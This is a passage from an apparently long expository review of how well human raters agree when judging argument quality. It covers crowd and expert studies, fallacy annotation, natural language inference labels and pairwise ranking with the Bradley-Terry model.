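The definitions do much less to explain the 0.73 correlation between sufficiency and effectiveness, since giving enough reason for a conclusion is different from persuading an audience of it. Perhaps well-supported posts are more persuasive, or the experts assumed they would be, since none of them observed an audience. The correlation could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a text pulls all of that rater's scores in the same direction. Having separate groups rate sufficiency and effectiveness would prevent any one person's impression from affecting both scores, but the same three experts scored everything, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

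A halo effect cannot be the full explanation, because some of the correlations are low. Sufficiency correlated at only 0.23 with appropriateness and 0.37 with clarity, so the experts could evidently judge a post well written but badly supported. The three high-level dimensions are harder to tell apart, because they correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.81 and with overall quality at 0.81 to 0.86.

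Correlations between one rater's scores on different dimensions are also much higher than agreement between raters. An expert's sufficiency and cogency scores correlate at 0.84, while agreement between experts on cogency has an alpha of 0.44. An expert's cogency score therefore seems easier to predict from that expert's sufficiency score than from another expert's cogency score. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only alpha is sensitive to differences in strictness between raters, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that scores depend a lot on who gave them.

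### Ten lay raters for each argument

The three experts had helped write the scheme they were applying. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a follow-up from the same year, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use it. They put the same 304 arguments on a crowdsourcing site and collected ten ratings of each argument on all fifteen dimensions. The 102 raters were offered ten cents for each argument they rated.

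The researchers then compared the average of the ten lay scores with the average of the three expert scores. Alpha was 0.43 for overall quality, 0.49 for local acceptability and 0.42 for local relevance, but only 0.27 for cogency, 0.18 for local sufficiency and −0.17 for global sufficiency. The low values are probably because the experts gave most posts a 1 for global sufficiency and more than half a 1 for local sufficiency, whereas an average of ten lay scores is seldom that low. When the researchers weighted each rater's scores by the rater's estimated reliability, alpha rose to 0.31 for local sufficiency and 0.19 for global sufficiency.

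Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude from their crowd study that lay raters handle the task almost as well as experts. But they compared agreement between two averages with agreement between two individuals, and averaging removes much of the noise. Romberg and colleagues later calculated alpha among the individual lay raters and found 0.10 for cogency and 0.14 for overall quality, at most about a third of the experts' values. If 0.14 is treated as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the average of ten raters.

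Five lay raters were too few to give stable results. The researchers split the ten lay ratings into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts'. On cogency, alpha was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other. On local sufficiency, it was 0.34 and −0.04.

The same paper also tests whether the dimensions are separate by comparing the experts' scores with lay people's judgments from an earlier study. The lay people had compared pairs of posts and given reasons for finding one less convincing, and the expert corpus contained both posts in 736 of the pairs. The complaint that a post had no credible evidence should match low scores for local acceptability and credibility. In the 115 pairs with that complaint, it matched low reasonableness scores better, with a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for local acceptability and 0.52 for credibility. The complaint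 that a post was off-topic had a correlation of 0.95 with both low local relevance and low global relevance, though only ten pairs had that label. The researchers concluded that some dimensions are hard to separate in practice and recommended simplifying the scheme.

### Four scores instead of fifteen

*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team led from the writing-software company Grammarly followed this advice in building GAQCorpus, a collection of 5,285 English arguments. The team redesigned the task over 14 pilot rounds with four trained linguists. Raters scored only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and, last, overall quality, on a five-point scale. The eleven finer dimensions appeared beside the scores as yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the justifications relevant to the author's point?",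 which raters read but did not answer. In the pilots, leaving out the answers made the task feel easier and did not affect agreement. But without the answers, nobody can tell from the data whether two raters who disagreed about cogency disagreed about acceptability, relevance or sufficiency.

The rewording also changed one criterion from whether a premise is "rationally worthy of being believed" to whether a justification is "acceptable/believable". A rater could take the new wording to mean whether people do believe the justification, rather than whether they should.

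To test the new design, Ng and colleagues had lay people rate 200 arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus, again ten times each and on the corpus's three-point scale. Compared with the earlier crowd, alpha between the lay and expert averages rose from 0.27 to 0.46 for cogency, from 0.13 to 0.48 for effectiveness, from 0.33 to 0.48 for reasonableness and from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality. Ng and colleagues give the earlier figures for effectiveness and reasonableness as 0.38 and 0.13. The new study also used different raters, new examples and only a subset of the arguments, so fewer scores may not be the cause of the improvement.

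*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes the finished corpus. Its texts are 70 to 200 words long and come from three kinds of site: 2,085 answers to legal and ethical questions on Yahoo! Answers, 2,100 debate posts and 1,100 restaurant reviews. Raters treated a review's star rating as its conclusion and the text as its premises. Either ten lay people or up to three linguists rated each argument, except for 1,138 that both groups rated.

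| | Cogency, linguists with each other | Overall, linguists with each other | Cogency, linguists' average with crowd's | Overall, linguists' average with crowd's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Debates | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Reviews | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The first two columns come from pilot rounds with 146 answers, 150 debate posts and 50 reviews. Lauscher and colleagues infer from the last two columns that the difficulty of the task depends heavily on the kind of text. But the linguists agreed about overall quality about equally on all three kinds. The raters also rated the debates first, so inexperience may partly explain the low figures there. And if answers on Yahoo! range from careful advice to jokes, that wider spread of quality would raise alpha without making any single answer easier to judge.

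Asking for fewer scores did not help the crowd distinguish the dimensions better. For debate posts, the crowd's average scores on the different dimensions correlated at 0.83 to 0.96, so the four averages for a post carry little more information than one. These correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.84 from the Dagstuhl experts, because averaging removes much of the random noise in individual scores and so raises correlations. The linguists' scores differed more from dimension to dimension.

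Two of the linguists agreed on the cogency of one post but disagreed on its effectiveness. The post, on whether a government may censor speech, supports censorship with lines such as "Everyone wins", after a remark about firing squads. Both linguists gave it 4 out of 5 for cogency. For effectiveness, one gave it 1 because they saw no irony in it, and the other gave it 5 because they thought the irony worked. Their overall scores were 2 and 4, which on their own would have hidden the agreement on cogency.

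Romberg and colleagues calculated agreement among individual raters for both corpora. For the Dagstuhl arguments, they included ratings by students with no experience in the field. Other researchers have since had language models rate the same arguments.

| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl, three experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Dagstuhl, students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
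| Dagstuhl, crowd | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GAQCorpus, linguists | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GAQCorpus, crowd | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The GAQCorpus rows cover 538 arguments. Its crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the Dagstuhl crowd did, but its trained linguists agreed much less than the Dagstuhl experts. Pooling the Dagstuhl students' ratings with the experts' reduced alpha for overall quality to 0.13, below the value for either group alone. The students therefore seem to have partly shared a standard that differed from the experts'.

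### Two coders with a detailed codebook

Much higher agreement on the finer dimensions is possible. In *What Pulls the Strings?*, Sanei, Amiri and colleagues (2025) applied the taxonomy to discussions about how easy five open-source programs are to use. Two of them scored 25 threads and wrote a codebook defining low, medium and high on each finer dimension for this kind of text. One of the two then scored the rest, refining the codebook while doing so, and another researcher used it to score a sample of 61 threads. Cohen's kappa between the coders averaged 0.77 over the finer dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.12. In the Dagstuhl corpus, the best pair's alpha on those dimensions ranged from 0.26 to 0.47.

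The second coder belonged to the same team and had worked on an earlier stage of the analysis. Posts about a missing keyboard shortcut also raise fewer questions of value than posts about the death penalty. Because Sanei and colleagues changed the instructions, the raters and the subject matter together, their result can't show how much of the higher agreement came from the codebook.

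## Judging one criterion or one inference

Raters have fewer chances to disagree when they answer one question about a text than when they score it on fifteen dimensions. Stab and Gurevych, for example, asked raters only whether an argument's premises were sufficient for its claim.

### One question about a paragraph

Stab and Gurevych took their arguments from 402 student essays. They treated each body paragraph as one argument, because only 4.3% of these paragraphs contained more than one. They wrote guidelines using 64 of the 1,029 paragraphs and discussed 20 more with their three raters, who were non-native speakers with excellent English. The raters then independently marked each of 433 paragraphs as sufficient or insufficient.

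Raw agreement was 91.07%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. The paper presents the first figure as the share of arguments on which all three annotators agreed, but it must be the average over the three pairs of annotators. Full agreement on 394 of the 433 arguments would give 90.99%, and on 395 would give 91.22%, so no whole number of arguments gives 91.07%. The average over pairs is 91.07% if all three annotators agreed on 375 arguments and split two to one on the other 58. They therefore disagreed on about one argument in seven.

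Kappa and raw agreement together imply that the raters marked about 74% of the paragraphs sufficient. When one rater marked a paragraph sufficient, another agreed about 94% of the time, compared with about 83% when the first marked it insufficient. The raters could therefore identify weak arguments fairly reliably, which does not follow from the 91% raw agreement alone.

Stab and Gurevych read through the disputed arguments to find out why the raters disagreed. Many had a modal verb in the claim, like the "can" in the argument about television and communication, which some raters overlooked. Others had a vague quantity, such as "many", "some", "various" or "large number". One essay claims that "Living in big cities provides many opportunities" and mentions jobs, bars and clubs for meeting people, and shopping malls and cinemas. These examples are enough to support the claim if "many" means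 several, but perhaps not if it means a great number.

In both cases, the raters may have applied the same standard of evidence but read the claim differently. Stab and Gurevych recommend including instructions in the guidelines on how to treat such words, but they did not test whether this helps.

The final labels give little evidence for the suspicion that raters see longer arguments as better supported. A program that used only the number of words and sentences did no better than one that called every argument sufficient, and removing length from a program that also used other information made almost no difference. In the Dagstuhl debate posts, by contrast, length alone predicted the sufficiency scores fairly well. The effect in the essays may have been limited to one rater, who marked unusually few arguments insufficient and whom the other two could outvote.

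The words that best separated the two labels included "example", "instance", "my", "me" and "friend". Stab and Gurevych take this as a sign that examples and personal experience are weak support. It also suggests that the raters may have agreed partly because they followed a simple rule, that one example or personal story is not enough. Applying such a rule too quickly would explain the mistakes with "can".

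A single question about sufficiency can ask a rater to judge several inferences at once. The paragraphs in Stab and Gurevych's study averaged 4.5 sentences. One that they give as an example of sufficient support argues that cloning will help people who need organ transplants, because cloned organs will match the patient and cloning shortens the healing process. The organs will match, it says, because doctors can grow them from the patient's own stem cells. A rater who marks this paragraph sufficient accepts one inference from stem cells to a good match and another from a good match and faster healing to a benefit for patients. Two raters who mark it insufficient may object to different inferences.

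### One premise at a time

Stab and Gurevych also tested the other two criteria of cogency, relevance and acceptability, on individual premises. Two annotators read 100 arguments in which the claim and premises were already marked, and judged whether each premise was relevant to the claim and whether it was acceptable. The guidelines defined an acceptable premise as undisputed common knowledge or a fact. The researchers tried several versions of the guidelines, but kappa was only 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability, which they considered too low for building a corpus.

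They attribute the low values partly to how rare the flaws were. Only 15% of the arguments had an irrelevant premise, and only 14% of all premises were unacceptable. This is the kappa paradox again. If each annotator marked 14% of the premises unacceptable, a kappa of 0.26 corresponds to raw agreement of about 82%, but when one annotator marked a premise unacceptable, the other would have agreed only about 36% of the time.

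Judging acceptability also requires knowledge that judging sufficiency does not. A rater can judge sufficiency by assuming that cloning shortens healing and asking whether that would be enough to show a benefit. But the rater needs to know something about transplant medicine, or at least about what other people believe, to judge whether the premise is undisputed.

### Which statement supports which

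Before judging whether a premise is relevant, a rater must work out which statement the writer offers it for. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, measured agreement on this step in the same 402 essays. Three annotators, following 31 pages of guidelines, read each essay in full, marked its claims and premises, and linked every premise to the statement it supports or attacks. All three annotated 80 of the essays independently. For each of the 4,922 ordered pairs of statements within the same paragraph, the researchers checked whether the annotators agreed on the presence of a link.

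The table sets their results beside the other judgments of these essays.

| Question | What each judgment covers | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the premises enough for the claim? | A paragraph | 3 | 0.77 |
| Does the writer use this statement to attack that one? | Two statements | 3 | 0.74 |
| Does the writer use this statement to support that one? | Two statements | 3 | 0.71 |
| Is this premise relevant to the claim? | A premise and a claim | 2 | 0.44 |
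| Is this premise common knowledge or a fact? | A premise | 2 | 0.26 |

In these essays, annotators did not agree more when they judged smaller units. Support and relevance both concern how one statement bears on another, but their kappas are far apart. One likely reason is that annotators who mark a support link are only identifying what the writer intends as a reason. If an essay argues that a train will be late because the railway has repainted its carriages, the repainting counts as support even though it is irrelevant. Words such as "because" and "therefore" often show which link the writer intends, but not whether the reason is good.

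The annotators marked only 0.9% of the pairs as attacks, but still reached a kappa of 0.74. Unacceptable premises were much more common than attacks, so rarity alone can't explain the low agreement on acceptability.

Raw agreement and kappa imply that when one annotator marked a support link, another marked it too about three-quarters of the time. The paper's confusion matrix gives 60.5%, apparently because it counts each disagreement twice and each agreement once. Almost all disagreements about support were over whether the two statements were linked at all. One annotator saw support where another saw an attack in fewer than 2% of them. Annotators agreed less about where a premise belonged when the paragraph had several claims or a chain of reasoning.

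Agreement on links also varies with the kind of text. Stab and Gurevych list a kappa of 0.83 for three experts annotating texts of up to five statements, and 0.43 for German scientific articles, where annotators chose among four kinds of relation.

But some people find even short texts difficult. In *Ranking the annotators*, Peldszus and Stede (2013) gave 23 German texts to a class of 26 undergraduates. The students had a five-minute introduction, half an hour to read six pages of guidelines and 45 minutes for the task. The researchers had written each text to have exactly five statements, all relevant to the argument. One text argues that shops should stop selling energy-saving light bulbs because they contain toxic substances, such as up to five milligrams of mercury, unless the bulbs are virtually unbreakable, which they are not.

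| What the student decides about each statement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on the writer's side or an opponent's? | 78% | 0.52 |
| Is it the main claim, a support or an attack? | 72% | 0.58 |
| The same, with two kinds of support and two of attack | 61% | 0.47 |
| Does it work alone or together with another statement? | 73% | 0.46 |
| Which statement does it support or attack? | 58% | 0.49 |
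| All of these at once | 44% | 0.38 |

The last row is low partly because two students count as agreeing only if they match on every decision. Some students also seem to have misunderstood the task or given up on it. The researchers classed 39 of the 115 statements as attacks, but one student marked only one, and another left 37 statements unlabelled. Peldszus and Stede ranked the students by how well they identified the main claims, and the six best reached a kappa of 0.69 on the full task. Finding the main claim is part of that task, so selecting students this way favours agreement, but the result still shows that some people can learn the scheme in under an hour and a half.

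The students had particular trouble distinguishing rebuttals, which argue that a statement is wrong, from undercuts, which argue that a reason does not support its conclusion. Merging the two labels for an opponent's statements raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.50, more than merging any other pair. Even among the six best students, when one marked an attack as an undercut, another was more likely to call it a rebuttal than an undercut.

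The light-bulb text shows why this is hard. The researchers classify "unless they are virtually unbreakable" as a rebuttal of the demand to withdraw the bulbs. A student could reasonably call it an undercut, because an unbreakable bulb would still contain toxic substances, but those would no longer be a reason to withdraw it. A rater faces the same difficulty when deciding whether an argument's fault lies in a statement or in the step between statements.

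### Whether one sentence follows from another

Language researchers have collected many judgments of single inferences for a task called natural language inference. A rater assumes that one sentence is true and decides whether a second is true, false or still open. The rater doesn't have to judge whether the first sentence is acceptable, so the task is close to assessing an argument's inference by itself. The pairs are not arguments, though, because nobody offers the first sentence as a reason to believe the second.

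Researchers usually collect a few labels for each pair and take the majority as the correct answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked whether this hides real differences of opinion. They took 100 pairs from each of five existing collections and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

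People's ratings should cluster around a single value if they disagree only because they are careless or unsure, but may form two clusters if they understand the sentences differently. For each pair of sentences, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that could have more. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a second that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. For example, raters were divided over whether swatting something implies using force.

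Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each pair on which only three of the first five raters had agreed in two widely used collections, SNLI and MNLI. These pairs made up about 15% of each evaluation set. The new raters had to pass a test on pairs with obvious answers, and the researchers kept checking them with such pairs and blocked those who did badly.

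| First sentence | Second sentence | First five raters | 100 new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 true, 2 open | 50 true, 50 open |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 true, 2 open | 7 true, 93 open |
| Men out for a drink find a strikingly attractive blonde at the bar | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 false, 2 open | 56 false, 44 open |
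| A man sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols | He has spotted Adrin preparing to fire | 2 true, 3 open | 94 true, 5 open, 1 false |

Adding raters resolved the disagreement about the headphones and the pistols, overturning the original majority both times, but the parachute pair stayed evenly divided. The majority label changed in 25% of the chosen SNLI pairs and 32% of the chosen MNLI pairs. The chosen pairs were only those that had already divided the first raters, and the pairs whose label changed make up about 4% and 5% of the full evaluation sets.

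Even 100 raters do not always settle which answer is more popular. Nie and colleagues gave 200 of the pairs from each collection to another 100 people. The two groups had the same majority answer on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Five raters can agree where a larger group would not. When 50 people labelled 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five raters had been unanimous, they disagreed much less than raters did on the chosen pairs, but they were not unanimous on every pair.

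Some of these splits probably come from how strict the raters are. Raters chose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither", with instructions to pick the best category if they felt uncertain. The woman with headphones could be listening to a podcast, which rules out "definitely" if the rater takes the word literally. A rater judging sufficiency must also decide how strict to be, but without the word "definitely" as a guide.

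Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They asked for the same kind of judgment about two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. After adjustment for how each person used the scale, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most raters thought that boating might or might not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal that focused on what people do on the water, many decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought picnicking was possible.

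Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people default to the same interpretation when they have little context, and that a longer text gives them more to interpret differently. But they call the experiment exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to read. Fatigue should scatter the ratings without creating separate clusters. The evidence for separate clusters got stronger from words to sentences but hardly changed from sentences to paragraphs, so fatigue could explain the second rise in variance.

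### Finding, locating and naming a fallacy

Raters who look for fallacies, or recognised types of bad reasoning, have to do more than answer a yes-or-no question. They have to notice a mistake, decide which passage contains it, and name its type. Two raters may agree that there is a mistake but disagree about where it is or what to call it.

In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) compared agreement at different levels of detail. They marked fallacies in 200 English texts, including online discussions, political debates and quiz examples, and agreed on the labels. When they found more than one label defensible, they accepted them all. Four other people then marked 20 of the texts.

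The researchers scored each person with F1, which combines the share of the person's marks that match the reference with the share of the reference marks that the person found. A perfect score is 1. They calculated F1 for the exact fallacy, for three broad classes (appeals to emotion, fallacies of credibility and fallacies of logic), and for whether a passage was fallacious at all. F1 doesn't correct for chance, but the last column gives the score for random labels on all 200 texts.

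| What has to match | People with the reference | People with one another | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious or not | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Broad class | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Exact fallacy | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.01 |

Agreement falls sharply when the exact label has to match. The top-row score is less impressive than it looks, since random labels already score 0.44. The researchers also derived that score from the exact labels rather than from a separate question. The reference often accepts several labels, which makes it easier to match than one person's answers. Helwe and colleagues nevertheless take the higher scores against it as evidence of its quality.

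People can choose different names for the same objection. In one of the examples, the argument is that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. Someone who sees no connection between the two elections will call this false causality, while someone who thinks a past win helps, but that other things matter too, will call it causal oversimplification. Both would answer no if asked whether the premise is sufficient for the conclusion.

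In other cases, the disagreement comes from what people know. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" This is a sensible warning to someone who thinks the virus spreads on surfaces, and an appeal to fear to someone who thinks it doesn't. They disagree about whether an unstated premise is acceptable, but this appears in the data as a disagreement about a fallacy.

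Looking for one fallacy at a time is a simpler task, but agreement between annotators varies. Helwe and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.79 between two groups of workers who looked only for personal attacks. In a study where annotators checked online comments for one of eight fallacies at a time, kappa averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 across fallacies.

Experts who have worked together for a long time can agree better on both where a fallacy occurs and which type it is. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. They worked in five rounds, spending about 380 hours between them. After each round, they discussed their differences, corrected slips and kept the disagreements they considered genuine.

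Agreement on the final annotations, measured by gamma, was 0.62 for locating fallacies and 0.54 for naming them. Gamma is a chance-corrected coefficient for marked passages that can overlap or differ in length. Ramponi and colleagues conclude that finding the passage was the main difficulty, since agreement dropped only a little when the experts also had to name the fallacy. In the MAFALDA test, agreement fell sharply when people had to name the fallacy. The results differ perhaps because the experts had discussed their labels after each of five rounds, while the four people in the MAFALDA test marked only 20 texts.

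The experts' figures also measure agreement after discussion. Helwe and colleagues cite a study of propaganda techniques in which gamma rose from 0.26 to 0.60 after the annotators reconciled their differences.

The two experts agreed much more about some fallacies than others. Agreement was 0.71 for slogans and for doubt, which means questioning someone's credibility, and 0.67 for personal attacks. It was lower for several fallacies that involve irrelevant or insufficient reasons: 0.50 for hasty generalisation, 0.44 for red herrings and 0.34 for cherry picking, the lowest of all 20 types. To recognise cherry picking, a rater has to know what evidence the writer left out, and the post rarely provides that. Agreement was not always lower for flaws of reasoning than for matters of wording, since it was 0.66 for slippery slopes and only 0.44 for emotionally loaded language.

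## Scoring and comparing whole arguments

Someone choosing arguments for a speech or ranking posts on a debate site wants to know how good each argument is as a whole. Researchers collect such judgments either by asking raters to score one argument at a time or by showing them two arguments and asking which is better.

Raters who differ in strictness give different scores even if they would put the arguments in the same order. Comparison avoids this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer A to B. But it takes far more work, since scoring 30 arguments takes 30 judgments and comparing every pair takes 435. Raters who disagree about what makes an argument good will also still choose differently if, for example, A is better supported and B is better written.

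### Choosing the more convincing argument

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected comparisons of posts from two debate portals, drawn from the same collection as the posts in the Dagstuhl corpus. For each of 32 topics, they took 25 to 35 posts on the same side of a question and formed every possible pair, 16,927 in all. Five crowd workers judged each pair, either choosing the more convincing post or calling the two equally convincing, and gave a reason. The instructions told them to be objective and not to judge whether the posts were true.

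In one pair, both posts argue for compulsory physical education. The first claims that lack of physical activity has killed 112,000 people so far in 2011. The second says that some children understand nothing except physical education, "especially rich children of rich parents". Four workers preferred the first post, because of its statistics, its point about health or the harshness of the other post. The fifth called them equal because neither cites evidence, which is a reasonable objection, since the first post gives no source for its number. But workers were not supposed to mark the post down if they found the number unbelievable, though someone rating acceptability would have to.

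The workers' reasons show that "more convincing" covers more than cogency. In a sample of 200 reasons, many praised a post's facts, examples or logic, but others praised its moral viewpoint or calmer tone. In *What makes a convincing argument?*, Habernal and Gurevych later labelled 26,000 of these reasons. Romberg and colleagues match the resulting dataset to local relevance and local sufficiency, but also to clarity, credibility, appropriateness and emotional appeal. Two workers can therefore choose different posts without disagreeing about whether the premises support the conclusion.

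Habernal and Gurevych report no kappa or alpha because other researchers had questioned whether such agreement coefficients suit crowdsourced data. They used a program that estimates each pair's correct label and each worker's reliability from the workers' answers. In their pilot study, the most reliable worker on each pair matched the estimated label 93.5% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often two workers agree, and it is high partly because the program rates workers as reliable if they match its estimated labels and bases those labels mostly on the workers it rates as reliable.

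Habernal and Gurevych also checked whether the labels form a consistent order, without cycles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. After they left out ties and uncertain labels, about 400 pairs per topic remained on average, and their method dropped about 35 of these because they would have created a cycle. They conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict ranking if ties are not allowed. But raters who often disagree can still produce a nearly consistent order.

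### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns pairwise choices into scores. It gives each argument a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring argument i to argument j is:

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 15 raters compare each pair of three arguments, A, B and C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit their votes exactly:

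| Comparison | Votes | Share for the first | Probability from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 5 | 0.67 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67 |
| B against C | 10 to 5 | 0.67 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |
| A against C | 12 to 3 | 0.80 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 |

Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Real votes rarely fit this neatly, so the best strengths usually only approximate them. The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. Odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C multiply to give 4 to 1 for A over C, even if no rater compared A with C. Researchers can therefore rank many arguments without having raters compare every pair.

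The ranking in this example is clear, but the raters barely agree. When 15 people split 10 to 5, only 55 of the 105 pairs of raters make the same choice. Over all three comparisons, pairs agree 57% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone chose at random. A ranking from many raters can be stable for the same reason an average score can.

The model also assumes that the arguments can be ranked in a single order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 votes to 5, every argument wins 15 votes and loses 15. The model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split on each pair, although the raters favoured one argument by two to one in every pair. This could happen if A is the best supported, B the clearest and C the most moving, and raters notice different qualities in different pairs.

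In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (2020), Gienapp, Stein and colleagues adapted the model for crowdsourcing. They took a tie to mean that two arguments' strengths were too close for a rater to distinguish. An argument that wins every comparison would have no finite best-fitting strength, so they added an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against each real argument.

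Gienapp and colleagues tested how many comparisons they needed, using 20 topics from Habernal and Gurevych's data with 32 arguments each. The full set for a topic has 496 pairs, each judged by five workers, for a total of 2,480 judgments. A single judgment on each of 368 pairs produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from the full set. This correlation measures only how well a sample recovers the crowd's ranking.

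For their own corpus, Gienapp and colleagues collected 41,859 choices among 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Workers chose the better argument separately for logical quality, rhetorical quality (persuasiveness and style) and dialectical quality (contribution to the debate). Only one worker judged each pair, according to Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), who had language models repeat the comparisons in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. Agreement between workers therefore cannot be measured. It would be particularly informative for the logical comparison, which concerns cogency.

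Gienapp and colleagues had workers judge new pairs rather than give second judgments on the same pairs, because new pairs improved the ranking slightly more. In their test, having two workers judge each pair, with half as many pairs and about the same number of judgments, lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.91. That design would have let them measure agreement between workers while making the ranking only slightly worse.

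### Scoring and comparing the same arguments

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), a team at IBM, used both procedures on one collection. Its 6,257 arguments were 8 to 36 words long and were written by members of debate clubs and people attending the team's events. Between 15 and 17 crowd workers judged each argument or pair. Kappa was 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs, which suggests that comparison is much more reliable, although the two tasks also differed in several other ways.

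| | One argument | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would you recommend it, as it stands, to a friend preparing a speech? | Which one would most people prefer? |
| Selection of items | Every argument collected | Pairs of similar length whose scores differ by at least 0.2 |
| Reasons for excluding raters | Errors or low agreement on which side the argument takes; answering yes too often | Errors or low agreement on which argument is better |
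| Average kappa | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Toledo and colleagues selected pairs using each argument's score, which was the share of raters, from 0 to 1, who would recommend it. They left out pairs with similar scores because they wanted pairs that were likely to have a clear winner, which makes agreement easier. For pairs, they also excluded raters whose average kappa with the others on the comparison question itself was below 0.15, which directly favours a high kappa. For single arguments, they instead excluded raters based on agreement about which side the argument was on.

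Some of the difference could also come from the wording. The question about pairs asked raters to predict which argument "would have been preferred by most people", so a rater who finds A more cogent but expects most people to prefer B should choose B. Raters may agree more about what most people prefer than about their own standards.

Choices between two arguments were also more reproducible than scores for single arguments, but this is not clear evidence that comparison is more reliable. When new raters judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, the share choosing the first argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, Toledo and colleagues split the existing raters into two groups, whose scores correlated at only 0.53. However, each group could have as few as seven raters, compared with about 16 for each pair. By the Spearman-Brown formula, increasing the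 groups from seven raters to 16 would raise the correlation to about 0.72. The remaining difference may be due to how the 500 pairs were selected, since they came from a set on which at least 70% of the original raters had agreed.

The two procedures still produced similar orders. The argument with the higher score won 75% of the comparisons, and 84% when the scores differed by more than 0.5. Of 892 sets of three arguments in which every pair was compared, 96% had a consistent order. This is less impressive than it seems, because random choices would give a consistent order 75% of the time and leaving out close pairs makes inconsistent orders less likely.

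Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, then scored 30,497 arguments on 71 topics by asking ten raters the same yes-or-no question about each. Average kappa was 0.12, although the team had selected its 600 raters for their reliability in earlier tasks. The raters were evidently reading the arguments, since kappa was 0.83 on which side each one took. They saw one argument at a time, so the 0.12 doesn't measure agreement on comparisons. Ng and colleagues nevertheless cite it as agreement on a pairwise task and conclude that this simpler task did not improve agreement.

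With ten raters per argument, even such noisy answers produce usable scores. When Gretz and colleagues split the raters into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.13 for one rater, close to the kappa of 0.12, and about 0.59 for all ten. The scores also predicted new pairwise choices when the gap between them was large:

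| Difference between the two scores | Higher-scored argument wins |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% |
| More than 0.75 | 100% |

These percentages exclude pairs on which fewer than 70% of the seven new raters agreed. Fewer than 1% of all possible pairs have a gap above 0.75, so the last row applies to very few of the choices a user of the scores would face.

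An argument's score also depends heavily on its wording, because raters had to imagine someone using it unchanged in a speech. An argument that subsidised student loans would help people "reach excelent education" scored 0.05 out of 1. Its reason is relevant, but its wording is unsuitable for a speech. Three experts later rated 100 of the arguments from 1 to 3 on ten of Wachsmuth and colleagues' dimensions. The highest- and lowest-scoring fifths differed most on global relevance, by 0.72 points, and on effectiveness, by 0.64. The yes-or-no question therefore seems to measure how useful an argument is for persuading an audience. Kappas of 0.10 and 0.12 on that question are poor evidence of how well the same people would agree about whether the premises are sufficient.

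### Which argument would persuade a judge

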